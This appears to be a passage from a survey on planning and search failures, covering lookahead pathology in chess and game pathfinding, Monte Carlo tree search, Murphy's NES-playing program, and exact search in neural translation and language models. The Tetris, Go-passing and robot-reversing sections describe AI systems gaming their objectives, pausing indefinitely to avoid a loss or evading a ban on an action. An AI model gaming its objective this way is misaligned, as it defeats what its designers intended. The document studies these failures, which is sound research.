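Positions close together in a chess game tend to have similar values, since most moves change the balance only a little. Beal added this similarity to the original model by making some groups of sibling positions (those reached from the same parent) all wins or all losses. With 16 moves per position, lookahead begins to reduce the error once about 30% of positions belong to such groups. In the two-move tree with 10% errors, putting half the positions in identical pairs gives an error rate of about 9.5% after two plies, compared with 14.1% when siblings are independent. Beal also set the model's parameters to match the endgame of king and pawn against king, and lookahead again helped.

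Chess games can also end early. Nau describes Pearl's analysis of a class of games that all last the same number of moves. To avoid pathology in these games, the evaluation's error would have to fall by more than half with each extra ply. When Pearl scattered early endings through the tree, the pathology disappeared. An early ending such as checkmate gives the search an exact value to back up instead of an estimate. According to Wilson and colleagues, Pearl thought sibling positions in real games were not similar enough to explain why those games avoid pathology, and proposed early endings instead.

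Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search*, argues that neither property is necessary. Beal's model allows only wins and losses, so mistaking one for the other is as likely in a one-sided position as in a close one. Luštrek's version gives positions real-number values and adds an error of fixed typical size to each. From an even starting position, a short search reaches mostly close positions, and a longer search reaches more that are clearly won or lost. The error is less likely to make a clear win look like a loss, so the evaluation makes fewer serious mistakes at greater depth. This was enough to remove the pathology even without similar siblings.

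The pathology returns if the evaluation scale has too few values. Each level of minimax discards the highest and lowest values, so a coarse scale soon has only two left. Many chess programs use thousands of values, so they can search much deeper before this happens.

Wilson and colleagues describe experiments by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko on the endgame of king and rook against king, in which deeper search could make the estimated values of positions less accurate while improving the choice of moves. The evaluation's errors were similar across the positions being compared, so they shifted all the values together and left the ranking mostly intact. Nau's theorem and the board-splitting results are about moves, but Beal's calculation is about values, so it does not by itself prove that a program will play worse.

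Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought these explanations together using simulated games, two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarize the three factors that they found most important:

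- **Branching factor**, the number of moves per position. More moves make pathology more likely.
- **Local similarity**, how closely the values of nearby positions agree. Less similarity makes it more likely.
- **Granularity**, the number of different values the evaluation can return. Fewer values make it more likely.

Chess has a high branching factor, which makes deeper search more likely to choose worse moves, but its similar neighbouring positions and fine-grained evaluations reduce that risk. Nau and colleagues still found situations in all three real games where looking further ahead made decisions worse.

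### Finding a path across a game map

Lookahead pathology can occur without an opponent. Bulitko and colleagues reported it for a single agent in 2003, in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, and later work found it in a practical task, planning routes for characters in computer games. These games often have to move many characters at once, with only a few milliseconds to plan, so a character may start walking before the program has worked out the whole route.

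In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko tested an agent on 1,000 pathfinding problems, using five maps from a commercial role-playing game. The maps had between 2,765 and 16,142 open squares, and the shortest route in each problem had a length of 90 to 100. The agent looked d moves ahead, with d from 1 to 10. For each square at the edge of its search, it added the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining distance. It then walked all the way to the square with the lowest total and searched again. At first, the estimate ignored obstacles. After each search, the agent raised the estimate for its current square if the search had shown it to be too low, which eventually got the agent out of dead ends.

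Luštrek and Bulitko called a problem pathological if increasing the lookahead by one move made the route longer at least once between depths 1 and 10. By this measure, 92.8% of the problems were pathological, or 93.7% when they counted wrong moves instead of route length. The definition is lenient, since one increase out of a possible nine is enough, but most problems had two or more.

Most of the pathology came from how the agent searched while travelling, rather than from the maps themselves. When Luštrek and Bulitko placed the agent on individual squares and checked only its next move, a deeper search turned a correct move into a wrong one on just 3.9% of squares. When they averaged over as many random squares as the agent visited in a typical problem, still only 16.9% of problems were pathological.

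They tested four explanations, changing one part of the procedure at a time:

| What they changed or measured | Pathological problems, by wrong moves |
|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.7% |
| Judged moves only on the squares the agent visited, the same squares at every depth and without learning | 23.2% |
| Ignored the learned estimates when judging moves | 70.4% |
| Searched again after every move | 34.7% |
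| Replaced estimates that were too low with ones that were too high | 86.1% |

The 23.2% is only a little above the 16.9% for random squares, so the agent's tendency to visit difficult squares explains little. Learning mattered more, because an agent with a short lookahead revisits the same squares more often and gains more from its corrected estimates. It can therefore outperform an agent that looks slightly further ahead.

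The largest improvement came from searching again after every move. An agent that looks ten moves ahead and then walks all ten searches only a tenth as often as one that looks one move ahead, so it loses some of the benefit of its deeper search. Searching after every move made routes 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above 1, but at depth 10 the agent had to examine 10.8 times as many squares per move.

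The last row of the table concerns choosing the lowest of many estimates. If estimates tend to be too low, the lowest is likely to be especially inaccurate, and a deeper search has more of them to choose from. Estimates that are too high have the opposite effect, because the lowest is then likely to be among the most accurate. Using overestimates made routes 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter, although problems with many separate increases became more common. Luštrek and Bulitko built these estimates from the true distances, which a real agent would not have, so the result is a reason to look for such estimates but does not provide a ready fix.

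A longer route also scores worse on the stated objective. None of the modifications in the table changed the destination or the penalty for each step, so this is an unusually clear case of a failure that depends on the planner.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search became well known through programs that play the board game Go. Instead of examining every line to a fixed depth, it grows its tree one position at a time. On each iteration, it follows promising moves down the tree, evaluates a new position, and adds the result to the running average of every position along the way. At each step down, the usual version, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

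average result + c × √(log(visits to the current position) / visits to the position after the move)

The second term favours moves that the program has rarely tried, and a larger constant c makes it explore more. Earlier work had proved that UCT finds the best move in the limit. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether a finite increase in search can make it choose a worse move.

They generated artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. Where the player to move can win, one randomly chosen move always keeps the win, and every other move loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. The rate ranges from 0, where every move keeps the win, to 1, where only one does. To see how realistic these games were, they used Stockfish to estimate the critical rate in chess positions. About 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled had rates above 0.9.

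Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that with a critical rate of 1 and a budget of N iterations, UCT is pathological whenever its exploration constant c is at least √(N³/(2 log N)), even if it evaluates every position perfectly. For 100 iterations, the threshold is about 330. Evaluations lie between 0 and 1, so with c this large the exploration bonus overwhelms them, and UCT explores all moves evenly.

Even with perfect evaluations, a search that averages over positions can obscure a correct early answer as it goes deeper. In a game with two moves per turn, the winning move leads to a position that is certainly won and the losing move to one that is certainly lost, so their shares of wins are 100% and 0%. One ply later the shares are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with every ply while the number of positions doubles, so the average is dominated by the deepest positions,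 which barely distinguish the moves. Minimax with perfect evaluations would not have this problem, because it assumes the best reply at each step instead of averaging over good and bad ones.

The required c is far larger than anyone would normally choose, but pathology appeared in the experiments at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games of at most 50 moves for each combination of settings and gave UCT budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. They drew UCT's evaluations at random from Stockfish's ratings of won and lost chess positions, then compared how often UCT chose correctly at each budget with how often it did so after 10 iterations.

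With a critical rate of 1, pathology appeared with every branching factor, value of c and type of evaluation tested. At 0.9, it was clearest when the branching factor and c were both high. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. Minimax was also pathological in these games, particularly at rates of 0.7 and above, even though the evaluations were fine-grained. Fine-grained evaluations may therefore protect against pathology less than they do in Luštrek's model if their errors follow a different pattern.

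The artificial games keep the same rate from start to finish, while in chess it varies, so the high rates in chess do not establish that UCT would play chess worse with more search. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether this happens in real games, and advise anyone using the method to plot its performance against its search budget first. The result also depends on the planner and the game. On Pearl's boards with independent marks, where minimax can get worse with depth, UCT showed few signs of pathology, but the tests covered only small boards because the whole game tree had to fit in memory.

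## A Nintendo-playing program that pauses Tetris instead of losing

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s home console, without being told what counts as winning. The program infers an objective from a short recording of a person playing, then searches for button presses that increase its value. Murphy published the paper at a humorous conference but noted that the work was real.

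In Tetris, the player packs falling pieces together to complete rows, which then disappear. Murphy's program stacked the pieces badly and never completed a row. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed Start, which paused the game, and never unpaused it. *Specification Gaming Examples* (git.nicholasjohnson.ch), a copy of a widely used list, records only that the program "pauses the game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing". This leaves out the bad stacking, which came first and has different causes from the pause.

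### An objective made of memory bytes

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games usually store values such as the score, the number of lives and the player's position at fixed places in this memory. Murphy assumed that winning always means some of these numbers going up.

A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros., World 2-1 comes after World 1-4, so the level number falls when the world number rises. The program therefore compares several bytes in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. It compares a later byte only if all the earlier ones are tied, so (2, 1) ranks above (1, 4).

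To build an ordering, the program adds bytes one at a time, choosing each at random from those that never make the ordering fall during the recording and that raise it at least once. It builds dozens of orderings this way, some from the whole recording, some from a tenth of it, and some from video frames spaced 100 or more apart (the NES shows about 60 a second). The spacing skips brief setbacks, such as Mario walking left to get around an obstacle.

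The program then ranks all the values that an ordering took during the recording and converts each to a fraction between 0 and 1. The ordering's weight is

weight = fraction at the end − fraction at the start

and the program replaces any negative weight with 0. A counter that rises at every frame starts near 0 and ends near 1, so it gets almost the highest possible weight, although it has nothing to do with how well anyone is playing. Some of the objectives learned for Tetris rose perfectly smoothly throughout the recording, and Murphy took these to be frame counters.

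The simplest scoring method Murphy describes adds up the weights of all the orderings that are higher after a sequence of inputs than before, regardless of how much they rose. If an ordering consisted of the score, a gain of 1 point would count the same as a gain of 1,200.

Murphy tells the program to maximize these weighted orderings, so they are its objective. In some games they are a poor substitute for good play. In The Karate Kid, for example, the player wins by reducing the opponent's health, but the orderings can reward only increases in byte values.

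### Forty futures

Murphy first had the program try all 256 combinations of the eight buttons at every frame and keep the best. Mario at most twitched in place, because one frame of input rarely affects progress in the next. Murphy then cut the recording into chunks of 10 frames and had the program try every chunk at each step and keep the best.

This worked better, but Mario still died often, because by the time a jump is visibly too short, no button can save him. The final version therefore keeps 40 futures. Each is a planned sequence of 50 to 800 frames, or about 1 to 13 seconds, which the program builds from random chunks. Each chunk has a weight, at first the number of times it occurs in the recording, and the program picks chunks with higher weights more often. It plays them in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can return to any saved moment. It repeats four steps:

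1. It takes the first 10 frames of each future as a candidate for the next move, adding random chunks if it has fewer than 40 different candidates.
2. It plays each candidate, follows it with each of the futures in turn, and compares the final memory with the memory at the start.
3. It commits to the candidate with the best score, which depends on the futures in which the orderings go up.
4. It drops the five futures with the worst totals, replaces seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best, and lengthens any that have become too short.

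That is as many as 1,600 trial runs for every sixth of a second of play. On a high-end desktop computer, an hour of searching produced about 16 seconds of the game.

The program finished the first level of Super Mario Bros. every time. It also used a bug that counts Mario as stomping on an enemy whenever he is moving down, even if the enemy is above him. The resulting bounce took him to a platform he would otherwise have missed. With the same settings, the program beat several levels of Adventure Island, another running and jumping game. Murphy reports in *Learnfun and Playfun*, a talk summary, that the method works on dozens of games without modification.

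### Why the pieces pile up

Murphy suggests that the program stacked its pieces carelessly because placing a piece earns a few points, which looks like progress. The game's rules only partly support this. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a piece that doesn't complete a row earns points only if the player holds Down until it locks into place, and then roughly one point for each row it falls.

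But memory contains other numbers that rise with each piece. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map* lists a count of all the pieces since the console was switched on, and separate counts for each of the seven shapes. Murphy found that some of the learned objectives jumped whenever a piece landed, and inferred that they included the score. The piece counts could have caused the same jumps. Either way, the program gains by placing pieces quickly.

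The length of the futures probably makes this worse. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* explains that on level 0, the slowest, a piece drops one row every 48 frames. On an empty board 20 rows high, a piece that falls by itself takes 912 or 960 frames to lock, depending on its shape. The longest future is 800 frames, so it ends before the first piece lands. Completing the first row takes at least three pieces, or about 2,800 frames.

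With Down held, a piece drops a row every two frames and lands in about 40 frames, so a single future can include many pieces. Futures that hold Down therefore include many rising numbers, while those that let pieces fall slowly may end before anything has happened. This is an inference from the game's timing, since Murphy used the same future lengths for every game. Futures that hold Down could also complete rows, but only if random chunks happened to put several pieces in the right places.

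### Where the pause comes from

As the screen filled, the program's play briefly resembled real Tetris. Murphy thinks this was because some of the futures now included the end of the game. When the stack is near the top of the screen, a piece has only a few rows to fall, so the game can end well within 800 frames. By then there was little room to repair the stack.

The Start button was available because a player needs it to get through the menus. Murphy's recording included presses of Start, so they went into the chunks, and the program also proposed them during play. Even before the game began, these presses made the program jump back and forth between the title screen and the menu for several seconds.

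Staying paused earned no points in Tetris, but it probably slightly increased the objective that the program was maximizing. Murphy writes that paused states in another game, Bubble Bobble, probably look like modest progress because memory locations such as the music cursor, which controls the music's playback, keep advancing. In Tetris, the frame counter is a likely equivalent. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* traces it to a routine that runs once per video frame, so it should keep rising while the game is paused.

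The frame counter alone does not explain why pausing would score higher than losing, because it should keep rising after a loss too. When the game ends, it draws a curtain over the board and, unless the score is high enough for an ending animation, waits for the player to press Start. Some other part of the objective must therefore fall after a loss. The curtain overwrites the bytes that describe the board, and a future that then includes pressing Start may lead to a new game with a score of zero. Murphy does not identify which change mattered.

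In Bubble Bobble, pausing helped the program. On its last life, it once paused for about a thousand frames, then unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. The search commits to 10 frames in every round, so it normally can't spend longer on a difficult moment. The pause gave it about 100 rounds to discard bad futures and try new ones while the monsters stood still. In Tetris, the same delay could help only if some future avoided a loss, and apparently none did.

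### The same program in other games

Murphy never changed the program one part at a time to see what caused the Tetris result, but some of its other failures provide similar evidence.

The clearest example happened in World 1-2 of Super Mario Bros., where a ledge with four coins leads to a dead end. Mario jumped up for the coins and then bounced against the wall until time ran out. To continue, he had to turn back and drop down among the enemies. While he was stuck, small scrolling glitches, the frame counter and the music cursor kept some numbers rising.

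Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computer time trying to fix the search. He had the program go back several hundred frames and try alternatives to what it had done, including versions with left and right swapped. He also raised the number of futures to 50. In one run, Mario took the coins, ran out of time, lost all his lives, started over and got stuck in the same place.

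While writing the paper, Murphy found a bug in the weights. The code treated every ordering as if it had started at 0, so the weight was the fraction at the end. An ordering that fell from 0.9 to 0.5 got a weight of 0.5 when it should have got 0. After Murphy fixed this, Mario took the coins, jumped back down and finished the level in each of about three attempts. More search had failed under the old objective, and a better objective worked with the existing search, so the fault was probably in the objective. Murphy concluded that simpler search might be enough and that the orderings needed more work. Some early versions had also got past the ledge, but he attributed that to luck.

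The program also failed because of how it chose which inputs to try. During development, it sometimes gave the "press no buttons" chunk so much weight that all 40 futures consisted of waiting. Waiting raises some of the orderings, for the same reason that pausing does, and the program increased the weight of chunks that seemed to make progress and threw out futures that did worse. Murphy capped the weights and reserved some futures for chunks drawn without regard to weight. He left the counters in the objective, so waiting still scored something, but the program now had alternatives to compare it with.

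The program failed at Pac-Man because the futures it considered were too short or too few. It ate most of the dots on the first level but wandered so far from the last 13 that none of those futures reached one. With nothing to gain in any of them, it ran into the ghosts. An exact planner would have gone back for the dots, which were still worth points. This failure is optimizer-driven, but it is not specification gaming, because running into the ghosts earned nothing.

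Whether the program avoided death depended on both the length of the futures it considered and the objective. When Mario dies, the game's memory changes little until he reappears at an earlier point in the level. Murphy notes that the longest future must outlast this delay, or the program cannot properly avoid death. In Bubble Bobble, the delay is short, and the program wasted its early lives because dying looked like a fast way to reach the corner where the player reappears. A longer future helps the program avoid death only if the objective is lower afterwards. In World 1-3, Mario jumped into the first pit, and Murphy suspects that this really was his best available future. Lives were not part of the objective, and going back one screen lowered it only slightly.

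### What an exact planner would do

Suppose the designer wants as many completed rows as possible, and the Tetris game was already lost when the program paused. The number of completed rows would be zero whether the game stayed paused or ended, so pausing did not make the result any worse for the designer. If losing lowers the objective and pausing does not, an exact planner would pause too. Looking further ahead would not reveal a loss, as it would in chess, because the game never ends while it is paused.

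It is harder to tell whether the planning algorithm or the objective causes the bad stacking, because that depends on how the objective adds up over a whole game. If the program compares only the first and last memory states, dropping a few pieces and pausing could satisfy the objective almost as well as expert play, because the game's score and counters would end higher than they started in both cases. The objective would then be the cause of the bad play.

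If every rise during the game counts, a longer game is worth more. This way of counting seems closer to Murphy's program, which makes a new comparison every 10 frames. Pausing raises only the counters, while playing on also raises the score and the piece counts. An exact planner would have to complete rows to keep the game going, so the stacking would be the planner's failure. Even so, an exact planner might complete four rows one at a time, for 160 points on level 0, rather than all at once for 1,200, because each row would count as a separate rise.

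The likely effects of changing one part at a time, described below, are inferences, because Murphy did not try these changes on Tetris.

| Change | Effect on the stacking | Effect on the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Remove frame counters and similar bytes from the objective | Stays bad | Earns less, but may still beat losing |
| Reward only completed rows | No reward for rushing, but the program still has to find a future that completes a row | Ties with losing, unless a new game resets the count |
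| Use longer futures | May improve if some futures complete rows | May start earlier, because more futures reach the end of the game |
| Remove Start once play has begun | Stays bad | Disappears, and the program loses |

Removing the Start button is therefore the simplest way to prevent the pause, but it would not make the program better at Tetris. Good play probably requires changes to both the objective and the search, as with the button that gives 4 points and the agent that looks only five steps ahead.

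Murphy was reluctant to ban the pause button. He suggested letting the search skip a turn instead, which would give it the extra time it got from pausing Bubble Bobble. In a lost game of Tetris, it might then skip turns forever, and the game would stand still as it did during the pause.

git.nicholasjohnson.ch lists other cases that depended on which actions were available. A program modelled on the Go player AlphaGo learned to pass forever if passing was an allowed move. Forbidding an action does not always work, however. One robot, rewarded for staying on a track, could only turn left, turn right or move forward. It learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns.

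Murphy's program could get around a ban on Start in a similar way. When it alters a copy of its best future, it has a one in seven chance of swapping several pairs of buttons, including Select and Start. If the recording contained a press of Select, the program could turn that press into a pause. It has also avoided losing without pausing. In a 2014 demonstration, it was about to lose an ice hockey game when it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, and the game ended in a draw.

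## Translation systems whose highest-scoring output is an empty sentence

Perfect search would have won the chess games that the programs failed to win and found the shortest routes across the game maps, but it made machine translations far worse. When researchers ran it on a typical translation system from the late 2010s, it returned an empty translation for more than half of the test sentences.

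### Adding up log-probabilities

A neural translation system learns from sentences paired with human translations. It writes a translation from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and the tokens so far. One token is an end marker, and the translation stops when the system picks it.

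The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(translation) = log P(first token) + log P(second token) + … + log P(end marker)

Each token has a probability below 1, so its logarithm is negative and every extra token lowers the total log probability. An empty translation consists of only the end marker, so its total has just one term.

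Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, give typical figures for a German–English system. The tokens of a correct translation have an average log-probability of −0.51, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%. Ending at once has a log-probability of −9.41, or about 1 in 12,000. A correct translation of 20 words therefore scores

20 × (−0.51) = −10.2

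and loses to the empty translation. With these averages, so does any translation of 19 tokens or more.

A long sentence may also have thousands of good translations. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so each good translation gets only a small share, while the probability of an empty translation all goes to one output.

### Wider beams, worse translations

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) defines the objective of the search as finding the most probable translation. In older statistical systems, a wider beam usually found translations that were better as well as having higher model scores. Koehn and Knowles tested neural systems on eight language pairs and measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation. The best beam width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian.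 Beyond the best width, quality fell in almost every case, mainly because the translations became shorter.

BLEU can fall steeply as beam width increases. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) reports English–French scores of 36.4 at a width of 5, 32.8 at 100 and 14.7 at 500.

Narrow beams avoid the empty translation because they usually discard it at the first step, before the scores of longer candidates fall below its own. A beam of width 5 keeps only the five most probable openings, and an end marker with a probability of 1 in 12,000 is unlikely to be among them. A beam of width 500 is more likely to keep it. The empty translation's score then stays at −9.41 while the other candidates' scores fall with every token, until the empty translation has the highest score.

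### Finding the exact optimum

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, managed to compute the exact optimum for neural translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so they could not list them all. But because every token lowers the score, they could rule out most translations after a few tokens:

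1. They ran beam search and took the score of its output as a floor.
2. They extended translations one token at a time, following each line to its end before starting the next and always trying the end marker first.
3. They abandoned a partial translation as soon as its score fell below the floor, since nothing added later could raise it.
4. Whenever a complete translation beat the floor, its score became the new floor.

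When no lines of search remain, the best complete translation found is certain to have the highest score possible. Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German news test. Their translation system was a Transformer, the network design most language models also use.

| Search | BLEU | Length compared with human translation | Search errors | Empty translations |
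|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

A beam of width 100 took ten times as long as one of width 10 and still missed the exact optimum for 53.62% of the sentences. Most of these misses were fortunate because the optimum was an empty translation. The beam of width 10 never returned an empty translation, so it missed the optimum for every sentence where the optimum was empty. On the other sentences, it missed the optimum only about one time in eight.

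For nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the highest-scoring translation was empty. Other designs also scored an empty translation highest, for 47.7% of sentences in a recurrent network, 41.2% in a convolutional one and 25.8% in a larger, highly tuned Transformer.

Stahlberg and Byrne then tested whether the empty translation was an isolated flaw. They required every translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source sentence and ran the exact search again. This search is slower, because longer translations have lower scores and the score floor rules out fewer of them, so they could finish only 73% of the test set. Many of the new highest-scoring translations were still much too short, at 0.3 to 0.5 times the length of the source.

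A further test, on 48.3% of the sentences, required exact search to produce translations of a fixed length. Without that requirement, exact search scored 27.2 BLEU on these sentences, and beam search with a width of 10 scored 37.0. Exact search also scored 37.0 when it had to match the length of the beam search output, and 37.9 when it had to match the length of the human translation. Exact search therefore did harm only when it could compare short translations with long ones.

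### Search errors that protect against a bad objective

The failure is objective-driven, because the exact optimum is the bad result. If BLEU stands in for the intended value U, the loss due to the planner in the full English–German test is exact search's score minus beam search's, or 2.1 − 30.3 = −28.2. The loss due to the objective is at least 28.2, since the best available translation is at least as good as the one beam search finds. The empty translation also counts as specification gaming, because exact search picks it for its score and it makes no progress toward a translation.

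The designers built the search to maximize the network's probability, so that probability is the objective and not only an internal estimate of quality. The evaluation function in a chess program is only an estimate, because the rules of chess define a win. Translation has no such rule, so even at the end of a sentence the search can score the result only by the network's probability.

Narrow search concealed the bad objective. Shi and colleagues use an older term for this, "fortuitous" search errors. The same thing happened with the agent that could only choose between walking at once and pressing its button six times. A short horizon can also keep a system in training from finding an exploit.

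This protection is unreliable because a narrow beam does not select for translation quality. The right width differs between language pairs, and engineers have to find it by testing. Improvements that allow a wider beam, such as a faster computer, can make the output worse. Stahlberg and Byrne found it unsatisfactory that the system needed "just the right amount of beam search errors".

### Repairing the objective

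The usual fix is length normalization, which divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens. In the example from Shi and colleagues, the 20-word translation then scores −0.51 and the empty one still scores −9.41, so the good translation ranks higher. This changes the objective from the probability of the whole translation to the average log-probability per token.

Length normalization solves most of the problem. On the subset where Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU. But beam search with a width of 10 had scored 37.0 without normalization, so exact search on the repaired objective was still slightly worse than beam search on the faulty one. Koehn and Knowles found that normalization raised the best quality in five of their eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell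 at larger widths.

Other repairs change how the network learns its probabilities. Shi and colleagues identified two causes of the high score for empty translations. The first is label smoothing, which trains the network to leave some probability on wrong tokens so that it doesn't become overconfident. Without label smoothing, the correct tokens in their example have an average log-probability of −0.40 instead of −0.51, so the 20-word translation scores −8.0 and beats the empty one, which scores −8.94. But with a beam width of 512, the system trained without label smoothing still returned empty translations for 43% of 200 German test sentences, compared with 52.5% with label smoothing.

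The second cause is that every training sentence ends with the same marker. The network learns to make this marker likely at many different positions, which also raises its probability at the first position, although no training sentence ends there. Shi and colleagues replaced the shared marker with a separate one for each sentence length. At the same beam width, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, but the output was still too short, at 74% of the length of the human translations. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) found that the empty translation scores higher than the beam search output much less often if the network can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero.

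In *Jam or Cream First?*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) trained a network in which good translations do not have to share probability. It gives each token a separate yes-or-no probability of being a valid next step, so several good translations can all score close to 1. In German–English translation, this raised the BLEU score of exact search from 23.7 to 39.1, almost the same as the 39.3 that the new network achieved with a beam of width 4. Only the objective changed between the two exact searches, which is strong evidence that the original objective caused the low score. The size of the gain depended on how heavily training penalized tokens absent from the human translation. A heavier penalty raised the score with the narrow beam slightly, to 40.3, but with the heaviest penalty, exact search again produced translations that were too short.

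### Is beam search biased toward good writing?

Meister and colleagues agree that high probability alone does not capture what people want from a text, but they don't think that narrow beams succeed by luck. They looked for a different objective that beam search maximizes exactly. Their answer uses surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token, which measures how unexpected it is. For greedy search, the objective is

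log P(translation) − λ × sum over all steps of (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available)²

They prove that as λ grows without limit, the exact optimum of this objective becomes the output of greedy search. A similar formula for sets of candidates gives beam search.

The penalty is large for the empty translation. Ending at once has a surprisal of 9.41 in the example above. If the most likely first word had a surprisal of 0.51, the penalty would be λ times 8.9², or about 79λ, while the empty translation's lead over the 20-word one is only 0.79.

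Meister and colleagues connect this to a theory from cognitive science, which holds that people prefer sentences that spread information evenly. In "the family that you cook for", the word "that" is optional. Including it signals that a clause is coming, so the next word carries less new information. Beam search may favour sentences that spread information evenly because it rarely accepts a very surprising token.

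To test the idea, they added several penalties for uneven surprisal to the objective. On the English–French test, BLEU at a beam width of 500 stayed at about 36 with the penalties, compared with 14.7 without them and 35.1 with length normalization. With a strong enough penalty, exact search did about as well as the best beam search. These results support the view that beam search has a useful bias, but they are weaker evidence that the bias works by favoring even surprisal. The two penalties that measured evenness most directly did worse than the others, possibly because a sentence made up entirely of surprising words also has even surprisal. The benefit may come from avoiding very surprising tokens.

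The original objective is still at fault under the rewritten formula. Designers had chosen plain probability as the target, so the bias comes from the planner, and the penalties represent something the objective lacked.

Search depth also matters. Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023), in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, gave beam search a lookahead, so it ranked partial translations by the best score they could reach within the next few tokens. A two-token lookahead gave the best BLEU overall, compared with zero, one or three tokens, while exhaustive search did very poorly. Unlike a wider beam, a lookahead of up to three tokens did not shorten the translations. Because the search was slow, they tested only 100 sentences, which leaves the exact best depth uncertain.

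### Tasks with one right answer

Neural networks that produce text do not always score the empty string highest. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied systems that produce the correct form of a word, such as the German genitive plural "Brüder" from "Bruder". They ran exact search in 90 languages, and the empty string was never the optimum for their Transformer. Exact search did not reduce accuracy, which was 90.37%, compared with 90.34% for greedy search. For a second type of network, the optimum was empty in 2.03% of cases.

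Forster and colleagues suggest that good answers don't have to share probability, because an inflected word usually has one correct form. Another possible explanation they give is that the systems had enough training data for such a simple task. In Zarma, a language with only 56 training examples, the second network's highest-scoring output was empty 81.25% of the time. The study could not determine which explanation was right. Inflected words are also short, so their scores are sums of only a few terms.

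Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give a mathematical argument for the first explanation, in which even perfect training does not help. Suppose an input has N equally likely good outputs, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead, also equally likely. A perfectly trained network gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. A bad output is the optimum if

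ε/10 > (1 − ε)/N

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, this requires an error rate above one third. For a scientific abstract that one could write in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, an error rate of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. If one example in a trillion were bad, a system that sampled from the network's probabilities would almost never produce a bad output, but exact search would always return a bad output. Better training alone would therefore not make the single most probable text a good target.

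### Larger language models

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on the language model LLaMA-7B, using 1,000 instructions. The highest-scoring output was empty for 70.7% of them. The shares were 16% and 7.7% for Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that other researchers had trained further to follow instructions. Some of the non-empty highest-scoring outputs were also useless, such as repetitions of the prompt. Empty outputs were least common for questions with a single factual answer and more common for open-ended requests.

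No one appears to have published an exact search of a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how often the most probable output of a current model is degenerate. Exact search may require too much computation. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that finding the most probable complete text can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute. Instruction training made empty highest-scoring outputs rarer in the LLaMA family, which is some reason to expect fewer of them now. But today's models write much longer answers, and each additional token lowers the score of a full answer.

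Recent surveys still treat the problem as current. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) warns that choosing the most probable continuation often produces repetitive and predictable text, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the likelihood trap. Neither survey measures the exact highest-scoring outputs. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini answered a logic puzzle correctly and gave that answer a much higher probability than the one alternative tested. This is weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because one would least expect the problem on a puzzle with a definite answer.

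Translation with language models still benefits from some search. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that a beam width of 5 consistently gave better translations than random sampling. *Salute the Classic* (2024), which repeated the work of Koehn and Knowles with the language model Llama 2, concluded that the beam-search problem may not apply to such models. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation network. Their paper, *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, found that about half of the languages benefited from a beam width of 7. They tried nothing wider because of the earlier findings. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) found that wide beams can also do harm when a system searches over reasoning steps, but there the cause is noise in the scorer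 that guides the search.

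## Planners that exploit errors in a learned world model

The translation systems failed because exact search found the outputs that best met the objective their designers had set. A planner that uses a learned world model can fail even when its objective is correct, because some of the predictions it searches through are wrong.

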